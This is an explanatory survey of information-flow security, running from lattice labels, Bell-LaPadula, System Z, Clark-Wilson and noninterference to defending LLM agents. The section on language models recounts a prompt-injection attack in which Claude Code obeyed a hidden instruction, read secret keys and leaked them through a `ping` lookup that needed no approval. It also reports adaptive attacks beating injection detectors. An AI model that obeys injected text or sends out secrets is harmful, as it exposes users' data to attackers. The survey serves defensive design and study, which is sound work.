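# Information-flow security policies, from the classical models to language-model systems

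## What is an information-flow policy, and why apply one to a language model?

An information-flow policy is a rule about where information may go in a computer system and what it may influence there. Examples are a hospital's rule that diagnoses must not reach its billing contractor and a bank's rule that an unverified web form must not change the destination of a payment. The idea comes largely from military computing around 1970, where files had classifications and people had clearances. Researchers later applied it to operating systems and programming languages, and more recently to assistants built on large language models, which are programs that write text by continuing whatever text they receive.

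Suppose a user asks such an assistant to read her mailbox, check the figures in a confidential salary file, and send a summary of both to her manager. She and her manager are allowed to see the salary file, but the mailbox also contains a message from a stranger. The salary figures could reach someone who isn't allowed to see them, which would be a failure of confidentiality. The stranger's message could also change what the assistant does, such as whom it writes to, which would be a failure of integrity.

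Confidentiality and integrity are nearly symmetric. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), following an early observation by Biba, describes confidentiality as keeping information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity as keeping it from flowing in from the wrong sources. But a system can also corrupt its own data by computing it incorrectly, without outside interference, so integrity in the full sense would require a proof that the program is correct. An assistant that misreads a salary table has damaged integrity in this wider sense, but rules about information flow can't detect the error.

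### Policy, model and mechanism

Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, in *Access Control* (2001), distinguish between a policy, a model and a mechanism. The policy is the set of high-level rules the system must guarantee, such as "salary figures may reach only people entitled to them". The model is a mathematical description of the policy, exact enough for proofs. It must define, among other things, what counts as a figure "reaching" someone. The mechanism is the software or hardware that enforces the rules, which in this example might be a function that inspects each outgoing email and refuses to send some of them. Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* (2001), uses "policy" and "model" in much the same way: a policy states which flows to allow and which to prevent, and a model is a framework for defining secrecy precisely.

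Separating the policy, the security model and the mechanism lets a designer compare two mechanisms against one policy, or change the policy without rebuilding the system. It also lets the designer argue for security in two steps, first showing that the security model has the desired property and then that the mechanism implements the model. Before either step, somebody has to turn a loose real-world requirement into exact rules. This is hard for assistants that take instructions in plain English, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, counts it as an open research problem.

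The classical mechanism is the reference monitor, a trusted component that intercepts every request. Nobody should be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough to verify. Requests come from subjects, which are active parties such as users and the programs that run on their behalf. They concern objects, which are passive things such as files. A program can be both, since one program can start or stop another. An access-control predicate, a true-or-false condition on the subject, the object and the operation, determines whether a request is allowed. In the mailbox example, the assistant is a subject, and the mailbox and the salary file are objects.

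Access control of this kind only checks whether a program may read a file. The assistant has to read the salary file to do its job, and the check does not restrict what it does with the contents afterwards. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that an owner who wanted to protect a file by read permissions alone would have to grant them only to programs that will not leak the contents, and access control cannot identify those programs. Information-flow control (IFC) enforces a policy on where information may go after a program has read it.

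*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that shows the difference between limiting permissions and controlling flows. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file. The assistant followed it, read secret keys from a local settings file, and ran `ping`, a command for testing network connections, in a way that made the address lookup send the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it could run `ping` without asking. The paper faults both the assistant's excessive permissions and the lack of control on flows. Tighter permissions would have helped, but a programming assistant may well need both to read settings and to use the network, and no rule forbade sending data from the settings file over the network.

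### Labels, lattices and joins

To block such a path, a mechanism must keep track of which data is sensitive after the data leaves its file. It usually does this with a label that travels with the data and records how secret the data is, how trustworthy it is, or both. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) treats labels mathematically, starting from a relation that specifies when information with label A may flow to a place with label B. Later authors write this as A ⊑ B. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, it can in effect copy *a* into *c*, so the relation must permit that flow too.

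When a program combines data labelled A and B, the result also needs a label. Denning sets two conditions for it. First, both A and B must be able to flow to the combined label. Otherwise a system could forbid `c := a` but allow `c := a + b`, and a programmer could evade the ban by setting `b` to zero. Second, the combined label must be able to flow anywhere that both A and B can, because a program could copy both values there and combine them. These conditions determine the least restrictive label that respects both inputs, called the join, A ⊔ B. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has such an ordering, a join for every pair, and a lowest element. The four military levels, from unclassified to top secret, form a lattice in a single line.

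Two very small lattices are enough for most purposes here. The confidentiality lattice has the labels L (public) and H (secret), with L ⊑ H, which means that data may flow from a public file to a secret one but not back. The integrity lattice has the labels T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. Trusted is at the bottom because ⊑ again gives the direction in which data may flow. Trusted data may go anywhere, including into untrusted text, but untrusted data may not go anywhere reserved for trusted data.

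*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft paper on assistants like the one in the example. It pairs the two lattices, which gives four labels.

| Label | Meaning | In the mailbox example |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | trusted, public | the user's request |
| (U, L) | untrusted, public | the stranger's message |
| (T, H) | trusted, secret | the salary file |
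| (U, H) | untrusted, secret | a summary that draws on both |

The last row is a join, which one computes part by part:

(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U ⊔ T, L ⊔ H) = (U, H)

The summary is as secret as the salary file and as untrusted as the stranger's message. Neither source may flow to the other's label, and (U, H) is the only label in the table to which both may flow.

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse to express that the manager may read the salary file but most of her colleagues may not. Costa and colleagues therefore also allow a label to be a set of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both, so the join is the intersection of the sets. For integrity, the label can be the set of possible writers, and the join is then the union, since anybody who could write to either source may have contributed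 to the result. Some agent systems also keep richer records of where data came from and who authorised its use, as *SPA* (2026) notes.

### Explicit flows, implicit flows and covert channels

Labels would be easy to maintain if information moved only when a program copied it. Here is a program in which it does:

```
salary = read("salaries")
report = salary
```

The second line transfers the secret directly, and Denning calls this an explicit flow. A mechanism can catch it by comparing the label of `salary` with the label of `report`. Now take a program that starts with the salary already in memory:

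```
report = 0
if salary > 100000: report = 1
```

No line copies the salary, yet anyone who sees `report` afterwards knows whether the salary exceeds 100,000. This is called an implicit flow because the choice of which instruction to run carries the information. It occurs even when the salary is low and the second assignment never happens, because the zero left in `report` shows that the salary does not exceed 100,000. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality depends on all the runs a program could have had, not just the one that happened, since a monitor that watches assignments as they happen has nothing to check on that run. Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider sees, builds on this by comparing runs.

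An assistant can leak information in the same way. If it books a meeting only when someone's salary exceeds a threshold, anyone who receives the invitation and knows the rule learns that the salary is above the threshold, even though the invitation doesn't state the salary.

Some leaks run through parts of the machine that nobody designed for communication. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing back to its owner. Besides writing to files or sending messages, the program could encode data in the bill for its services. It could open and close files that its owner also tries to open, so that each "file in use" error signals one bit. It could also vary its own workload and let the owner measure how much the whole computer slows down. Lampson reserved the name covert channel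 for the last of these, a path "not intended for information transfer at all". Later usage is wider. Sabelfeld and Myers count implicit flows among covert channels, along with running time, failure to finish, and the electrical power that a chip draws. Since no list of such channels is certain to be complete, they hold that a system protects confidentiality only relative to a stated model of what an attacker can observe.

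### A language model as a component of ordinary software

A language model takes in text, called its context, and generates more text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself cannot open a file or send an email. In the usual arrangement, as Costa and colleagues describe it, the application around the model adds a list of available functions, called tools, to the context. The model can then answer with ordinary prose or with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The application reads the request and decides whether to carry it out.

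The agent loop repeats this step. In the mailbox example, the context at first holds the developer's general instructions and the user's request. The model generates a call to a mail-reading tool, and the software runs it and appends the result, including the stranger's message, to the context. The model then receives the whole conversation as a single string and generates a call for the salary file, which the software also appends. On the third pass, the model generates a call to the mail-sending tool, with an address and a summary as arguments. On the fourth, it reports to the user that the job is done.

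Any part of a model's output may depend on any part of its context. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, treat each response as a random sample from a distribution conditioned on the entire conversation so far. The address in the third call should come only from the user's request, but the stranger's message may have influenced it, and there is no assignment statement an analyst could inspect to find out. Denning's method relied on knowing which values went into each result. Costa and colleagues cautiously give the model's output the join of the labels of everything it has read, so the whole third call, including the address, carries (U, H). As a result, labels only ever become more restrictive. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, blame this tendency, known as label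 creep, for blocking many possibly harmless operations.

Ordinary code sits between the model's request and its execution and can block the request, which makes it a good place for a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, with no assumptions about how it will behave. The monitor should stop a forbidden action whether it results from an attack, an error, or an unintended objective of the model's own.

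### Prompt injection and the trouble with filters

Most of this work addresses prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it was only meant to read. The stranger's message might contain an instruction to forward the salary file to an outside address. Database programmers faced a similar problem when users typed commands into form fields, and they dealt with it by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens. Developers have tried marking untrusted text with special delimiters, but persistent attackers have got past them.

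An obvious response is a filter, usually a second model that judges whether a text looks like an attack. Filters cost little to run and stop some attacks. But *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that people will only use a filter that almost never raises false alarms, and that filters need regular retraining as attacks change. Attackers who adapt also succeed much more often than the attacks in fixed test sets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search with access to the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested. That attacker was well informed, but repeated attempts can also defeat a much better filter. If a filter stops 99 in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

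One result appears to contradict this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, that filter ran in application code, outside the model, and was meant to keep planted secrets out of replies. A salary can also leak through a paraphrase or through the choice of whom to write to. The 15,000 failed attacks are strong evidence about those attacks, but they don't guarantee that the next one will fail.

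IFC instead labels text by where it came from. The stranger's message gets the label U because a stranger wrote it, and no wording can change that. The guarantee then depends on whether the labels are correct and whether every action goes through the check.

### Two policies for the mailbox

For the assistant in the example, a confidentiality policy could require that text drawing on the salary file go only to people entitled to read that file, which includes the manager but not the stranger. An integrity policy could require that nothing an outsider wrote influence whether the assistant sends a message, or to whom. The integrity policy deliberately does not cover the wording of the summary, since a summary of a mailbox must depend on the mail. A stranger can therefore still put a false claim into the summary, and the manager should read it with that in mind.

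Neither rule is sufficient alone. Costa and colleagues observe of a similar pair that the confidentiality rule limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. Under that rule, the stranger could not obtain the salaries, but could still cause the assistant to send the manager a message that the user never asked for. With only the integrity rule, an outsider could not trigger a leak, but a careless request from the user still could.

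The simple agent loop cannot do the user's job under both rules. When the model generates the call to send the summary, the stranger's message is already in its context, so the call carries the label U and the monitor must refuse it, even if the message was harmless. To send the summary and still obey the integrity rule, an assistant must choose the recipient without having read the mail.

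## How do access-control models decide who may read and write?

Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, writes an access-control predicate as a(s, o, r), which is true when subject s has right r over object o. The most direct way to define it is to list every case in a table. Ryan traces this idea to Lampson, whose access matrix has a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the set of rights that the subject holds over the object. If P is the matrix, then

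a(s, o, r) is true exactly when r ∈ P[s, o].

In an example from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then lets another process, Joe, run Code and read Data.

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

If Joe asks to write to Data, the reference monitor refuses because the cell where his row meets the Data column doesn't contain `write`. Joe's row, called a capability list, shows everything he can do. The Data column, called an access list, shows who can do what to Data.

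### Can a right leak?

The matrix changes as people create and share files, so today's table doesn't settle who will be able to read Data tomorrow. Harrison and colleagues describe the changes as commands. A command may test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a fixed list of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. The command for sharing a file looks roughly like this:

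```
give_read(x, y, f):
    if own ∈ P[x, f] then add read to P[y, f]
```

Before Sam shares Data, he may want to know whether Joe could pass the `read` right on. Joe can't under this command, because only an owner can give `read` away and no command transfers ownership. But if the system also had a command that let anyone with `read` pass it on, Joe could give it to every process on the machine.

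Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right when it enters the right into a matrix cell that did not already contain it. A configuration (the current subjects, objects and matrix) is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands starting there ends in a leak. Under this definition, even Sam sharing his own file counts as a leak. To get a useful answer about whether the configuration is safe, he first has to remove himself and anyone else he trusts not to share the file from the matrix.

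No algorithm can answer the question for every system. Harrison and colleagues prove this by showing that a matrix and its commands can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject and order the cells by giving each subject the right `own` over the next. A subject whose cell contains the symbol X has a right named X over itself. The subject for the cell under the head also has a right named after the machine's current state.

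Each move of the machine then becomes a command. Suppose a machine in state q, reading X, should write Y, move left and go into state p. The matching command checks that subject s owns subject s′, and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It deletes q and X, gives s′ the right Y over itself, and gives s the right p over itself. When the head moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject. At most one command can apply at a time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly, and the right named after the final state appears in some cell only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state.

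The proof depends on an unlimited supply of new subjects. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues show that the question is as hard as any problem solvable in a polynomial amount of memory, so the algorithm probably takes exponential time. If deletion is banned instead, so that rights can only accumulate, the question stays undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

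Harrison and colleagues also found a decidable case, in which every command performs only a single step. Such a command cannot both create an object and give anybody rights over it, so creating many objects does not help cause a leak. If a system has g kinds of right and starts with |S| subjects and |O| objects, a shortest sequence leading to a leak has at most g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 commands, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. For a system as small as Sam and Joe's, with four kinds of right, two subjects and four objects (subjects count as objects too), the limit is 61 commands.

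In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li showed that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman were wrong to ignore deletions in their proof. If every cell already contains a right, that right can leak only after one command deletes it from a cell and another puts it back. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the case it covers remains decidable. They also doubt that anyone would want to call restoring an old right a leak, and suggest asking instead whether a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start. That question is also undecidable in general.

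The single-step case is too narrow for real systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers must work with restricted or individual systems. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one such system, in which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the size of the system, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.

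### Bell and LaPadula's conditions

A system can also avoid the problem by comparing labels to decide access, though this gives up some flexibility. The best-known model of this kind began with Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) and later shaped the American government's criteria for evaluating secure computers. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents the model as a way to enforce the flow policies that Denning described with lattices.

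The clearest statement of the rules is in Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*. The state of the system includes a list of who currently has what access to which object. Access may let a subject observe an object, alter it, or both. Each object o has a label, class(o). Each subject s has a fixed clearance, clear(s), and a level at which it currently operates, level(s), which may be lower than the clearance. With ⊑ again giving the direction in which data may flow, a state must satisfy two conditions:

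- **Simple-security property:** if s can observe o, then class(o) ⊑ clear(s).
- **Star property:** if s can observe o, then class(o) ⊑ level(s); and if s can alter o, then level(s) ⊑ class(o).

The simple-security property applies the rule for paper documents that people may only read what they have clearance for. The star property prevents a program that legitimately reads a secret file from copying it into a public one. Its two halves together imply that if a subject can observe one object and alter another, the policy allows data to flow from the first object's label to the second's. Some subjects are exempt from the star property because their owners trust them to put information only where it belongs. A third condition requires that the access matrix also permit every current access.

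*Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), a UC Davis lecture course, gives an example in which a subject operating at High asks to write to an object labelled Low. The system refuses because High ⋢ Low, and the state doesn't change. The refusal doesn't depend on what the subject wanted to write. A person with High clearance who needs to edit a Low file has to work at the Low level, where her programs cannot open High files.

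Bell and LaPadula call a system secure if every state it can reach satisfies the conditions. Their basic security theorem reduces this to a check on single steps. The system is secure if and only if its initial state satisfies the conditions and no step adds an access that violates them or keeps one that has come to violate them. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, and Rushby considered it too obvious to write out in full.

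### System Z

People took more reassurance from the theorem than they should have. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean pointed out that one can prove the same theorem for plainly insecure models. The induction works for any condition on states, including one that lets everybody read upward and write downward, so it cannot show that Bell and LaPadula chose the right condition.

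McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then constructed a system that satisfies the original conditions and protects nothing. System Z starts in a secure state and has only one kind of step. Whenever a subject asks for any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, writes the permission into the matrix, and grants the access. Suppose that a clerk with clearance L (public) asks to read a salary file with the label H (secret):

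| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's clearance and level | L | L |
| Label of the salary file | H | L |
| Clerk's rights over it in the matrix | none | read |
| Clerk's current access to it | none | read |

Before the request, the clerk has no access to the salary file, so no condition is violated. Afterwards, the clerk and the file are both public and the clerk has permission to read it, so the conditions still hold. Every state therefore counts as secure, even though the clerk can now read the salaries.

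McLean concluded that no definition of security based only on secure states could be adequate. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that a single example cannot support such a general claim. McLean's claim is still hard to reject, because any condition on states that accepts each column of the table on its own must also accept the step from one to the other, unless the state records the earlier labels.

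Bell's main defence was that the model was never meant to capture everything people mean by "security". It defined the word by three properties and left others to be added. He agreed that a system with a rule like System Z's meets the definition, but denied that such a rule is always wrong. His example was a computer that forward observers carry into the field. If the enemy is about to capture it, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels all of them as unclassified. Designers can remove such a rule if they find it by accident, or keep it under restrictions if they need it.

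A designer can exclude System Z by adding tranquility, the principle that labels do not change after the system starts. McLean noted that the 1976 report on the model omits this principle and includes a rule that breaks it. Bell replied that the first report, from 1973, contains it. Both can be right, since they were citing different reports. Bell also described a weaker version, in which labels change only when an authorised subject explicitly requests it.

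Bell's defence is reasonable for the model as an aid to design, but others had made a stronger claim for it. McLean quotes the Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria, according to which the star property is enough to stop hostile programs from compromising information, and System Z is a counterexample to that claim.

McLean's proposed fix also has gaps. Under his conditions on steps, a step that grants access must not change any label, and a step that changes a label must change nothing else. This excludes System Z, but a system could still lower a file's label while nobody is using the file and grant access in the next step. McLean conceded that this could lead to breaches, and that even lowering a program's current level is dangerous if the program retains what it has read. So a label-based policy needs a rule about who may change labels, which neither the state conditions nor the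 theorem includes.

### Rules for integrity and for conflicts of interest

Biba applied the same structure to integrity. Ryan describes Biba's model as Bell and LaPadula's with the rules inverted, so a subject may not read objects of lower integrity than its own or alter objects of higher integrity. If the integrity labels are ordered T (trusted) ⊑ U (untrusted), the ordering already accounts for the inversion, and the star property applies as written. For example, the bank must not let an unverified web form change the destination of a payment. A program that reads the form must run at level U, and the table of destinations is labeled T. Since U ⋢ T, the program cannot alter the table.

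However, customers do change banks, and somebody eventually has to update the table because of something that arrived from outside. Biba's rules offer no way to do this. Clark and Wilson (1987) started from commercial practice and made the program part of the predicate. They replaced the matrix with a set of triples:

a(user, program, data) is true exactly when (user, program, data) is on the approved list.

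In Clark and Wilson's model, a bank clerk may change a payment destination by running an approved program that checks the new details and logs the change, but may not open the payment table in a text editor. They call such a program a well-formed transaction. They combine it with separation of duty, which splits a sensitive task between people so that one dishonest employee cannot complete it alone. For example, the clerk who enters a new destination cannot also approve it. The policy permits outside data to affect trusted data, but its protection depends on the approved programs being correct, which cannot be established by comparing labels.

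In all these models the answer to a request depends on the current rights or labels. Brewer and Nash (1989) added the subject's past. Their Chinese Wall policy is meant for firms such as consultancies, whose clients may compete with each other. For reading, the predicate is roughly:

s may read o if no client whose files s has already read competes with the client that o belongs to.

Suppose a consultancy advises two rival airlines and a brewery. A new consultant may open either airline's files, but once she has read one airline's plans, she may no longer open the other airline's files. She may still open the brewery's. A colleague with the same job who began with the other airline may open that airline's files and the brewery's, but not the first airline's. Ryan notes that labels can express this policy if clearances can change over time, and that a consultant's rights under it can only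 shrink.

### The confused deputy

An access check can correctly find that a program has permission to write a file and still let an outsider misuse that permission. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there because it kept usage statistics in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

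The compiler had the user's authority to write the debugging file and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy considers having the compiler refuse names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate files there. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

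His solution was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler another for the output file. Nobody could pass a capability for the billing file without already having one. Modern operating systems have something similar called file descriptors, which are numbers a program uses to refer to its open files. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a separate launcher with limited authority that opens the debugging file and gives the compiler only the descriptor.

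Capabilities don't prevent every confused-deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of freedom from these attacks. They proved that capabilities can guarantee it only under restrictions that make a programming language almost useless. Capabilities work well when the attacker has to hand over a reference to the target, but they can fail when the program already holds the reference and the attacker only influences whether or how the program uses it. Rajani and colleagues found that tracking where values came from gives the guarantee with fewer restrictions. They also showed that freedom from confused-deputy attacks is a weaker property than information-flow integrity.

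The mailbox assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority to read the salary file and send email, and the stranger's message can supply a recipient just as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. A check on the assistant's rights would allow both actions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, draws the same comparison for AI agents in general and recommends capabilities. They would help here, because an assistant with a capability to write only to the manager could not send the salaries to a stranger. But capabilities can fail when the stranger does not need to hand over a reference. If the assistant also held a capability to write to an outside accountant, the stranger's message could influence which of the two it used.

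### What "read" and "write" leave undefined

All of these predicates decide whether an operation may go ahead, and they protect information only if the operations move it in the expected directions. Rushby observes that Bell and LaPadula never formally defined "observe" and "alter", and relied on the reader's intuition. He makes their unstated assumptions explicit. An operation may change only objects that the user can alter, and both its output and the new values may depend only on objects that the user can observe. Without such assumptions the conditions have little content. Ryan points out that if the meanings of "read" and "write" were swapped throughout, the model would be just as consistent but would let secrets flow downward.

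Ordinary systems also leak information through operations not usually thought of as reading. In Ryan's example, a user with low clearance tries to create a file, and the system refuses because a secret file of that name already exists. The user learns from the refusal that the secret file exists, without having read anything. Letting each level have its own file of that name closes this covert channel, though others may remain.

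The Bell-LaPadula rules can also be too strict. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out that the rules generally stop a low-level user from copying one secret file into another, even if the user sees nothing of either file. The slides also argue that Bell and LaPadula give a method without stating its goal, which is like defining secure encryption by presenting one particular cipher. Noninterference states the goal in terms of what the low-level user sees. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* also finds the Bell-LaPadula model vague about its basic terms, but credits it with handling cause and effect better than some of its successors.

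## What does noninterference require of a system?

Access rules govern reading and writing, so they miss leaks through other operations, such as when a refused file name reveals that a secret file exists. Noninterference instead requires that each user see exactly what they would have seen if nobody had done anything secret. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the standard definition, though Ryan notes that it built on earlier work by Feiertag and Cohen.

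### Deleting the secret user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a state machine. At any moment the machine is in one state, and each command from a user may move it to another. The machine is deterministic, meaning that the same command from the same user in the same state always has the same effect. Two functions describe its behaviour:

- do(s, u, c) is the next state when user u gives command c in state s.
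- out(s, u) is what user u sees in state s.

A history w is a finite list of pairs (u, c) that records who gave which command, in order. Let run(w) be the state that the machine reaches from its fixed initial state after all the commands in w. For a group of users G, let purge_G(w) be the same history with every command from a member of G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ exactly when, for every history w and every user u in G′,

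out(run(w), u) = out(run(purge_G(w)), u).

The left side is what u sees after everyone's commands have run. The right side is what u would have seen if the members of G had issued no commands. For confidentiality, G contains the users with secret clearance and G′ the users without it. The same formula expresses integrity if G contains untrusted outsiders and G′ contains the people who rely on trusted data. In the mailbox example, deleting the stranger's message should not change whom the assistant writes to.

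Goguen and Meseguer define a policy as a set of noninterference requirements. For each pair of levels, the military policy requires that users at or above the higher level not interfere with users at or below the lower one. A requirement can also apply only to certain commands. For example, the rule that only the security officer may change permissions becomes the requirement that deleting everyone else's permission-changing commands would not change anybody's output.

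This definition rules out both the file-name leak and McLean's System Z, which let a clerk read the salaries. In System Z, deleting the command that put the salaries into the file changes what the clerk sees.

The result depends on whether `out` includes everything a user can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assume it covers all the information the system gives to users. Ryan points out that time does not appear in the model, so a machine that responds more slowly when secret users are busy can satisfy the definition. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude cases where someone works out a secret by combining facts they are allowed to see.

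### A counter that two users share

Suppose that an office system numbers documents with a single counter, which starts at 0. Hana has secret clearance and Leo does not. When either of them gives the command `save`, the counter goes up by one, and Leo can see its value. In this history, Leo saves a document, Hana saves one, and Leo saves another:

| | After Leo's first save | After Hana's save | After Leo's second save |
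|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the full run | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Counter in the purged run | 1 | no command | 2 |

At the end Leo sees 3 in the full run and 2 in the purged run, so Hana interferes with him. He hasn't seen any of her document, but he knows that somebody else saved one. A malicious program running with Hana's clearance could also send him a message by varying how many documents it saves between his own saves.

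A designer can repair the machine by using two counters, p and q. Leo's `save` adds one to p, and Hana's adds one to q. Leo sees only p, which ends at 2 in both runs. Hana may see both counters, because the policy doesn't restrict what Leo's commands reveal to her.

The drawback of this repair is that public and secret documents no longer share one series of numbers. McLean observes that most real systems tolerate some interference of this kind, for example in messages about available storage, because removing it would slow them down too much. Their operators may monitor the flow instead of blocking it.

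Testing histories can show that a machine is insecure, since one failure is enough, but it cannot show that the machine is secure, however many histories pass. Suppose the original machine showed Leo only whether the shared counter had reached 1,000. Every history with fewer than 1,000 commands would pass the test, but a history of exactly 1,000 saves, one of them Hana's, would fail.

### Checking single steps

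Goguen and Meseguer's answer, in a second paper, was to replace the requirement on histories with conditions on single steps, a technique known as unwinding. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a careful version of it. The person doing the proof first specifies which states are low-equivalent, meaning that they look the same to Leo. Write s ~ t for this relation. With only two users, as in van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, the conditions are:

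- **Output consistency:** if s ~ t, Leo sees the same output in s and t.
- **Local respect:** if Hana gives a command in s, the next state is low-equivalent to s.
- **Step consistency:** if s ~ t and Leo gives the same command in both, the next states are low-equivalent.

Comparing the full run with the purged run shows why these conditions are enough. Both runs start in the same state. When Hana gives a command, only the full run takes a step, and local respect keeps it low-equivalent to the purged run. When Leo gives a command, both runs take a step, and step consistency keeps them low-equivalent. They are therefore low-equivalent at the end, so by output consistency Leo sees the same thing in both.

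For the repaired counter, let two states be low-equivalent when they have the same p. Leo sees only p, Hana's command doesn't change p, and Leo's command adds one to p in both states. These three facts prove the machine secure for histories of any length.

The original counter has no suitable relation. Output consistency requires low-equivalent states to have the same counter value, but local respect requires n to be low-equivalent to n + 1. Rushby proves that every secure machine has a relation satisfying the conditions, so this machine is insecure. The relation he constructs treats two states as equivalent if no sequence of later commands would let Leo tell them apart.

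Unwinding also connects noninterference to access control. Rushby uses it to prove that a system satisfies noninterference if its labels are fixed and it obeys Bell and LaPadula's two properties, provided that "observe" and "alter" have the meanings he gives them. If a command can change the access rules, the designer has to check that command against the unwinding conditions too.

### Policies with a trusted intermediary

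Some policies allow data to pass from one party to another only through a third. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Messages enter as plaintext on the Red side and leave for the network on the Black side. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit called Crypto. The header goes through a separate unit called Bypass, because it must stay readable for the network to deliver the message.

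The notation u ⇝ v means that the policy allows u to influence v. The device's policy must allow Red ⇝ Crypto, Crypto ⇝ Black, Red ⇝ Bypass and Bypass ⇝ Black, but must forbid Red ⇝ Black. Such a policy is called intransitive because Red may influence Black through Crypto but not directly. Rushby proves that a designer can express a policy by giving each party a label from an ordered set if and only if the policy is transitive.

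The ordinary definition cannot express the intransitive policy. If Red must not interfere with Black, deleting all of Red's commands must leave Black's outputs unchanged, which is impossible because those outputs are made from Red's messages. If the policy allows Red ⇝ Black, it places no limit on direct communication from Red to Black.

Haigh and Young found a way around this in the late 1980s, and Rushby adopted their definition. They delete one of Red's commands only if no permitted chain of later commands connects it to Black. To find such chains, one reads the history backwards and keeps a set of the users from whom information could still reach the observer:

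sources(empty history, u) = {u}

sources(a followed by α, u) = sources(α, u), plus the user who gave a if that user may influence somebody in sources(α, u).

The new purge function, ipurge, keeps command a exactly when the user who gave it is in sources(a followed by α, u). Security requires u's output to be the same after the full history as after the purged history.

Suppose that Hana may influence a release officer, Rita, who may influence Leo. Hana writes a report, Rita releases it, and Hana then changes the report. From the end backwards, the calculation for Leo is:

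| Command | Users in the set after this command is added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hana changes the report | Leo | delete |
| Rita releases the report | Leo, Rita | keep |
| Hana writes the report | Leo, Rita, Hana | keep |

What Leo sees may therefore depend on the report that Hana wrote before Rita's release, but not on the change she made afterwards.

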